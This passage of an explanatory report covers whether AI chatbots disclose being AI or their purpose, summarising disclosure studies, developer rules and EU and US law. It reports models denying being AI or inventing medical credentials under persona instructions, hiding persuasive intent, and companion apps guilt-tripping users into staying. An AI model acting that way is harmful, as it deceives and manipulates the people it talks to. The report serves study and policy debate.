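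A reminder about purpose might work better, particularly if it appeared when a companion pleads with its user to stay. The user may not have in mind that the company earns more from longer conversations, and a notice could remind her, though it would be simpler to remove the plea.

### Admitting it when asked

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different minimum, which is that a model should always say it is an AI when someone directly asks, whatever character it is playing and whatever the deployer has told it. Gausen and Wallbridge work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

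Their main reason is that a label is part of the interface, which the deployer controls. A fraudster will leave the label off, and an honest company may forget it when connecting the same model to a telephone line, where there is no screen to show it. Behaviour that the developer has trained into the model stays with it in any interface. Answering on request also doesn't interrupt role-play. A user who is enjoying a story about a starship doesn't have to read notices, but she can step out of the story whenever she wants to check, and she gets the answer during the conversation, when she can still act on it.

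The proposal has to distinguish questions about what the machine is from questions about the role it is playing. The chatbot must always answer "Are you human?" truthfully. It doesn't have to disclose that it is a machine when asked "Are you my girlfriend?", because software can play that role while remaining software, and Gausen and colleagues treat "Are you a woman?" the same way. A question about the chatbot's childhood doesn't require disclosure either, although the chatbot may volunteer it. This rule works well for a user who knows she is in a story, but badly for a man on a dating site who believes he is writing to a woman and asks where she grew up.

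Gausen and colleagues considered a fixed safe phrase that would make any model identify itself, but rejected it. People would have to know the phrase, it would favour English speakers, and a dishonest deployer would know exactly which phrase to train the model to ignore.

#### What models do

To see how far models already behaved this way, the researchers put 20 versions of the question to six text models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. With ordinary instructions, most said they were AIs almost every time. When the system prompt gave them a simple human persona, with a name, a sex and an age, most did so less than half the time. When it also forbade them to admit it, every model's rate fell below 1.5%. When the researchers kept this ban but added an instruction to always tell the truth about being an AI, the rate stayed under 25%.

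Those models were already old when the paper appeared. *RealityTest*, published three months later, covers newer models and uses questions that real people wrote or spoke. The researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries a situation, such as a chat with a bank or a match on a dating app, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with a machine. They then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models that were playing those roles and had not been told either to disclose or to hide that they were AI. The table shows some of the text models.

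| Model | Admitted being an AI |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Grok 4 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 8% |

The speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. (The developers of several of these models have since released newer generations, which may behave differently.)

Disclosure rates for OpenAI's models rose from 13% with GPT-4o to 86% with GPT-5.1, so low rates aren't inevitable. But high rates didn't hold when the researchers told the three best text models and the three best speech models never to say they were an AI. Their rates fell to between 3% and 27%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had been close to 90% without a role, fell below 5%.

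Across the whole evaluation, 45% of replies admitted to being an AI, 35% claimed to be human, and 20% dodged the question, so not every failure to disclose was a lie. Text models disclosed about 61% of the time as companions, 40% in customer service and 17% in dating scenarios, where the deception does more harm. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model, so a company that tests its chatbot with a few neatly worded questions could get a very misleading result.

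*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) found a similar pattern when models played experts. Diep asked 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. With neutral instructions, the models mentioned being an AI in more than 99.8% of answers. When they played a professional, they mentioned it in 36% of answers on average, and in only 24% when playing a neurosurgeon. Some described a medical school and a surgical residency. The questions didn't ask directly about identity, so the models weren't necessarily denying that they were AIs, but their answers would mislead a patient.

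Diep also found that the deployer can largely correct this with one added sentence. Giving the neurosurgeon persona permission to be honest about being an AI raised disclosure from 23% to 67%, while a general instruction to be honest hardly helped. The models evidently treated the persona as an order to keep up the pretence unless explicitly told otherwise.

#### What the proposal would achieve

Assistants that admit to being AI when asked currently protect people mostly from careless deployers. If a company names its assistant Maya and doesn't consider whether it should admit to being AI, the better models will often still answer truthfully. But a company that wants Maya to pass as human can usually achieve this with a one-sentence instruction to the model.

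Gausen and colleagues think developers can get models to disclose that they are AI with methods already used for other safety rules. Developers could reward honest answers about identity during training, include system prompts that demand concealment in that training, and add a filter that detects questions about identity and checks the replies. The researchers describe disclosure built into the model as the only mechanism that a deployer can't remove alone. This claim is too strong for open-weight models, since a deployer can retrain the model or leave out the filter. It is more realistic for models available only through the developer's servers.

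A larger weakness is that people often don't ask whether they are talking to a machine. In *RealityTest*, only 31% of the responses were direct questions, even though the researchers had told people to find out. In other responses, people asked personal questions, requested a video call, or tried to check whether the company was genuine. People were least direct in the dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match. A mother who hears what seems to be her kidnapped son on the telephone is also unlikely to ask whether she is talking to software.

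Still, the people who ask care about the answer, unlike most people who see a label. However, the proposal covers only identity. A customer who asks Maya whether she is human would get a truthful answer, but one who asks whether she has been told to recommend the house brand might not.

### Developers' own rules

Some developers have published rules on what deployers may make a model conceal. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company's models should behave. It lets deployers give Claude another name and personality, but it doesn't let Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely and directly asks.

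This rule is close to what Gausen and colleagues want but slightly weaker, because a model can avoid denying that it is an AI without admitting it. It is therefore unclear how badly Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rule when its rate fell below 5%. Claiming to be human would break it, but changing the subject might not. For the person asking, a change of subject is better than a lie but doesn't answer the question.

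OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, both in its own products and in those that other companies build on them. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier update ranked the parties whose instructions a model should follow, and barred deployers from presenting a model as neutral while it secretly pushes an agenda. That ban concerns intent, so it is the more relevant rule for hidden promotion.

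Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment gives some idea of how such a rule works in practice. They used a system prompt to instruct an OpenAI model to argue for a policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. In five of the 1,500 conversations, the model declined and offered a neutral comparison instead. Participants knew a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the researchers weren't passing it off as neutral and didn't clearly break the rule. The result still suggests that users can't count on the model to reveal a purpose the deployer wants hidden.

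### Watermarks, robotic voices and proof of personhood

Other methods work regardless of what the machine says. A watermark is a pattern that software hides in generated sound, images or text so that people don't notice it but a matching program can detect it. Google's SynthID, for example, watermarks audio and text. Content credentials are signed records of a file's origin, attached to the file.

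Watermarks and fake-audio detectors are much more useful to an investigator who later has a recording of the call than to the person who answered it. Gausen and colleagues note that a watermark has to survive compression and conversion, and that detecting fake audio while someone is still speaking remains difficult. The user also needs to know that the detector exists, have access to it and understand the result. A missing watermark proves very little, because a fraudster can choose software that doesn't add one.

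Developers could disclose that a voice agent is a machine by giving it a recognisably robotic tone. Unlike an announcement, the tone would last for the whole call, so it would reach someone who wasn't listening at the start. Companies would have a reason to resist, since the truck drivers responded better to an agent that hesitated like a person. A rule requiring the tone would also need an exception for people who speak through a synthetic copy of their own lost voice.

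Proof-of-personhood credentials let people show that they are human, instead of relying on dishonest deployers to label their machines. A trusted organisation checks once that someone is a real person and issues a digital token, which they can show to a website without giving their name. This could stop one operator from running thousands of invented people on a forum. But it would shut out people who can't or won't get a credential, and others could lend or sell theirs. A credential also shows only that there is a person behind the account, so the mattress retailer's sales manager could hold a valid one while Maya answers the messages.

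## Laws on disclosure and manipulation

Since 2 August 2026, a company that offers a chatbot to people in the European Union has had to make sure they know it is a machine. In the United States, most of the law comes from the states, whose rules differ widely. Recent laws in both places deal more with disclosing what a chatbot is than with disclosing its purpose, although some older consumer laws also require sellers to reveal their purpose.

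### The duty to disclose in the EU

The duty comes from Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A mattress retailer that had Maya built for its website would therefore probably be a provider. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026), the EU postponed several other parts of the Act in July 2026, but this duty kept its August date and covers old systems as well as new ones.

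The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply with the disclosure duty, which they apply to voice agents, humanoid robots, companion chatbots and robotic pets. They aren't binding, but national authorities will presumably follow them. A chatbot can carry a label or open by saying what it is. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". On the telephone, a distinctive sound can support a spoken notice but can't replace it.

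One notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be needed for companions, for children, and for chatbots that give financial or health advice. It also expects a system to identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it, which is close to what Gausen and colleagues proposed. The duty applies to finished products, and the Commission only encourages developers of the underlying models to build disclosure in.

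Software that makes bookings or negotiates for someone has to disclose what it is and whom it is acting for. Google Duplex would have had to disclose both to the hair salon. This partly reveals the software's purpose, because people learn whose interests it serves, though not what its instructions are.

#### The exceptions

A provider needn't disclose what is already obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It wants almost no room for doubt, and it doesn't accept that people recognise chatbots just because they know chatbots exist. Characters in a single-player video game qualify, as do coding tools sold only to professional developers, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't. The exception also doesn't cover a chatbot open to the general public if children or people with cognitive disabilities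 may use it and find its nature less obvious. The retailer would therefore have to label Maya even if nearly every customer recognised her as a chatbot.

The other exception is for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Commission gives an undercover AI agent as an example, so a suspect in an online chat may have no right to know that they are talking to a machine. The authorising law must state the purposes and provide safeguards, but it needn't name the software. Police chatbots that take crime reports from the public are not exempt. The Commission includes assistants that collect witness statements in this group, so a witness has a right to know that the interviewer is a machine.

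The Act also excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell a voice agent from a human. A covert experiment like the one on Reddit might therefore fall outside Article 50, though research ethics would still apply.

Article 50 also covers some forms of deception that labeling a chatbot would not reveal. A company that uses software to read people's emotions must tell them, so a sales robot could not secretly study a customer's face. Anyone who professionally uses a deepfake, such as a cloned voice, must disclose that it is artificial.

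### When does a plea become illegal manipulation?

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive techniques added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which a case must meet. A companion app that answers every goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", one of the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues tested, would be banned under this article only if it met all four.

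First, somebody must put the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The app's owner plainly does.

Next, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The plea probably qualifies. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones designed, or objectively aimed, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting a psychological weakness. People may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it, so the ban can cover open guilt trips, which Susser and colleagues don't regard as manipulation.

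It doesn't matter whether anyone at the company intended the chatbot's plea, because a system can learn manipulation from its training. But the Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company took appropriate precautions against serious harm. That condition reduces any advantage a company might gain by never reading its chatbot's conversations.

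The third condition is harder to meet. The technique must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they otherwise wouldn't. The Commission wants a substantial effect, and in the experiment this plea kept people only 26 seconds longer than a neutral reply. A user whose companion talks her into staying up until three in the morning most nights would have a better case. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but can consider a particular person when the manipulation is personalised.

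Finally, the changed behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up. In the Commission's examples, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide, may fall under the ban, but one that uses humanlike features to keep people more engaged, without causing unhealthy attachment or other serious harm, doesn't.

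Most pleading companions probably fall between these examples, and a regulator would have trouble proving which ones the ban covers. It would need to show a plausible causal link between the pleas and the harm. Even the month-long ChatGPT trial couldn't establish that heavy use causes loneliness, and a company would cite that in its defense. The Commission also advises reading the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

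#### Vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if this causes significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, since such users may be less able to make one. The Commission's examples include a system that simulates emotions to children in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment and keeps them talking.

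The Commission doesn't count loneliness as a social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. Both bans therefore protect a lonely nine-year-old, but usually only the first protects a lonely forty-year-old.

#### Hidden selling

Hidden promotion would rarely meet the AI Act's condition of significant harm. The Act doesn't seem meant for a customer who pays £100 too much for a mattress, for example. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 suits this case better because it has no such threshold and already requires a form of intent disclosure for sales. It treats a trader's failure to reveal commercial intent as misleading if the intent isn't apparent from the context and the omission is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. A sleep-advice chatbot that concealed that it was designed to sell mattresses would probably break this rule, even if everything it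 told people was true.

#### Enforcement so far

A breach of the Article 50 duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. National authorities are responsible for much of the enforcement, and they have been slow to organise. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The Commission's AI Office has its own powers over the developers of general-purpose models, including, since August, the power to fine them.

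There is no well-known case against a chatbot under either article yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents. The best-known European penalty for a companion chatbot was under privacy law. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages. The July amendments added two bans to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, but these concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

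### Three kinds of state law in America

California's 2019 bot law is more an anti-fraud law than a disclosure rule, because a prosecutor must prove intent to deceive even if the bot's user gave no notice. The law forbids using a bot online to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and so make a sale or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing the bot is a complete defence.

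The law leaves a lot out. It doesn't cover the Zurich researchers' Reddit accounts, which weren't selling anything or seeking votes. If Maya passes as a human saleswoman but describes the mattresses accurately, the retailer can argue that it didn't deceive anyone about the content of the conversation. The law also doesn't apply to telephone calls, because it covers only websites and apps.

*State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, by the law firm Wiley, compares the general disclosure duties in Maine and Utah, which don't depend on fraud. Maine requires disclosure whenever a chatbot could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, but doesn't specify when the notice must appear. Utah requires disclosure without a request in riskier conversations connected with licensed occupations, such as those about health, law or money. Otherwise, a business there has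 to disclose only when a consumer clearly asks, which is a weakness because people often don't ask.

The third kind of law covers companion chatbots. Twelve states had passed one by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Nearly all exempt customer service chatbots.

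California's SB 243 and Washington's HB 2225 show how much these laws differ. The table also includes the newest law, which New York's governor signed on 28 October 2026. Its text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California, SB 243 | Washington, HB 2225 | New York's new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
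| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that can sustain a relationship or elicit an emotional response | Nearly all generative chatbots that hold a conversation |
| Notice that it is an AI | When a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors | Left to an earlier New York law: at the start and every three hours |
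| Claiming to be human | No express ban | Forbidden with all users | Forbidden with minors |
| Forbidden with minors | Sexually explicit material | Also praise that prolongs use, simulated romance and discouraging users from leaving | Twelve features, including flattery and emotional appeals |
| Who can sue | People the violation injures | The state and private parties, under consumer law | The attorney general |

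California's SB 243 requires companion apps to give minors a reminder every three hours, but unlike Washington's law, it doesn't forbid the apps from begging minors not to log off. Neither law forbids such pleas to adults, although Washington's does prohibit companions from claiming to be human.

Rules that California added in September 2026 will require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The audits could reveal tactics that no legislator thought to list, if the auditors look for them.

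Several states also forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals. California bars them from implying that they hold a health care licence, and Colorado's companion law has a similar rule that also covers dietitians and attorneys. These rules address false claims of credentials, which a chatbot can make even when it is labelled as an AI.

### New York's list of forbidden features

New York's new law regulates how chatbots may interact with minors instead of relying on notices. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions. It may not claim a personal or professional relationship with the child, offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter, or ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings. It also may not encourage secrecy or use personal information from an earlier session.

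The ban on emotional appeals clearly covers "Please don't leave, I need you!" It is less clear whether the law covers "I want to say one more thing", which is more effective but not obviously an emotional appeal. The law does mention outputs that maximise engagement, but only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general could close this gap, because the law allows regulations that extend it to other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

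In other respects the law covers too much. It forbids a chatbot to present itself as a *fictional* human character, so a fifteen-year-old couldn't interview a chatbot playing Napoleon for a history project. It also covers the use of personal information from an earlier session, which would include a maths tutor remembering that a pupil panics in tests. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports the Business Council of New York State's argument that the bill would in effect shut minors out of essential tools. This seems exaggerated, since a chatbot can explain photosynthesis without expressing affection, but a cautious company may well find it cheaper to exclude children than to test for twelve features.

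The law also affects adults, because a company must check users' ages before offering them the features forbidden for minors, and can't just take their word for it. Each violation can cost the company up to $25,000, and a court can order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it. Shops are exempt if their chatbots can't respond on subjects unrelated to the business. A mattress shop's chatbot, for example, may talk to teenagers about mattresses if it can't discuss their family problems.

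State prosecutors have sued AI companies without waiting for these laws. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under ordinary consumer-protection law, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* mentions that Kentucky had reportedly filed the first state suit against a companion chatbot company.

### Voice agents and federal law

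Federal law in the United States does not generally require chatbots to be disclosed, but it restricts automated telephone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed to them. In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. Companies therefore need a person's consent before using an AI voice to sell them something by phone. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for at least $500 a call.

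In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial judges may interpret the Act for themselves and don't have to follow the FCC, although it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice isn't artificial. A more practical limitation is that these restrictions apply only to calls the company makes, so they don't protect a customer who rings the shop and reaches Maya.

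The Act requires consent to the call, but a customer who ticked a box months ago may still mistake Maya for a person when it calls. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring companies to mention AI when they ask for consent and to announce it at the start of each call. It also proposed protecting people with speech or hearing disabilities who use artificial voices to make their own calls. The FCC had not adopted the disclosure rule by the end of 2025.

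Another federal rule, the Telemarketing Sales Rule of 1995, does cover purpose. A telemarketer who calls someone must promptly say who the seller is, that the call is meant to sell something, and what is being sold. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it still applies when a company has software make the call. A caller who complied with both this rule and the FCC's proposal would disclose identity and intent in about ten seconds.

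The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices of any kind. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000 to settle. The following year the agency ordered seven companies to explain how they test and make money from companion chatbots. It did not accuse them of breaking the law.

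### Should deployers have to disclose their purpose?

The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, is a possible model. A political advertisement must carry a label saying that it is a political advertisement, who sponsored it, which election or vote it concerns and whether the sponsor targeted it at particular people. A linked notice gives further details, including how much the sponsor spent. A similar rule for chatbots would require a campaign's chatbot to state who pays for it and what it is trying to persuade people of. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that these disclosures would weaken the chatbot's influence more than an identity label would.

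Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU because they considered the regulation's requirements unworkable, and small campaigns lost the cheap online advertising they had relied on. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose is easier, because the deployer has usually written it into the system prompt and can summarise it in a sentence. Disclosure is harder for systems that received only a target, such as 10% more sales, and found their own tactics, but the deployer could at least disclose the target.

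A disclosure can be true but too vague to inform the customer, such as "Maya helps you find the right mattress." A regulator could require companies to disclose, in standard wording, whose products the chatbot has instructions to recommend, and could check the disclosure against the system prompt when someone complains. Publishing the whole prompt would be more informative, but it might expose trade secrets and help people evade safety instructions, and few customers would read it. A disclosure rule is useful against companies that regulators can locate, though it won't stop a fraudster who runs an open-weight model from abroad, whose fraud is already illegal.

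In the United States, the strength of the free-speech objection depends on whether the conversation is commercial or political. The Supreme Court has long let governments require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising, and a sentence about whose mattresses Maya recommends qualifies. Political speech has stronger protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court upheld a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. Someone who used a chatbot to make the same argument could claim the same right. Courts have been more willing to accept disclosure requirements for organisations that pay for campaign advertisements, so a rule limited to paid political chatbots would have a better chance of being upheld.

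### A duty of loyalty

Legal scholars including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed that companies should owe duties like those of a doctor or lawyer to people who trust them with personal information. Under a duty of loyalty, a company that runs a companion couldn't use what users confide to sell them things against their interests, even if its terms allowed it. Unlike New York's list, this duty would cover tactics that nobody has invented yet. It resembles Danaher's idea that a companion betrays its user if it secretly serves an advertiser, but it puts the duty on the company.

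In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that Balkin's version of the duty would conflict with directors' existing duties to shareholders, who profit from the behaviour it would forbid. A lawyer can usually serve a client well and still get paid, but a companion app that earns money from attention loses revenue whenever it encourages a user to stop talking and go to sleep. This conflict makes the duty more expensive for the company, but it is also why users need the protection. The duty's vagueness is a more serious problem. It isn't obvious whether a loyal companion may charge £15 a month, mention its premium version, or keep talking to a man who has few other friends and says he enjoys it. Courts would need years to settle these questions, and until then companies wouldn't know what they were allowed to do.

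The duty of loyalty also doesn't suit every chatbot. Customers don't expect a shop assistant to be loyal to them, and Maya needn't be either, provided they know she works for the shop. The duty fits companions, health advisers and general assistants better, because people go to them for help and tell them things they wouldn't tell a salesman.

### Limits on emotional design

Legislators could extend rules like New York's to adults, but doing so would face the strongest free-speech objection. A ban on "personal opinions" restricts speech because of its content, which American courts rarely allow. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. In 2025, however, it upheld age checks for websites with sexual material. New York's ban on sexual content is therefore easier to defend in court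 than its bans on flattery and opinions.

Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over the death of a fourteen-year-old who had used Character.AI declined to hold at that stage that it did. Even if a chatbot has no right to speak, adults may have a right to hear what it produces, including the flattery that some of them want from a companion.

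A narrower rule could apply only when a user tries to leave. After a clear goodbye, the app would have to end the conversation and wait until the user wrote again. This would prevent it from using guilt, threats or the promise of one more thing to keep the user talking, without anyone having to classify those tactics, and it wouldn't affect the rest of the relationship. The rule might also survive a constitutional challenge more easily, because it would regulate when a chatbot may reply, not which opinions it may express. An inspector could check compliance by repeating the test that De Freitas and colleagues ran on companion apps. The rule would need an exception for users who seem to be in danger, for example when a goodbye reads like a suicide note.
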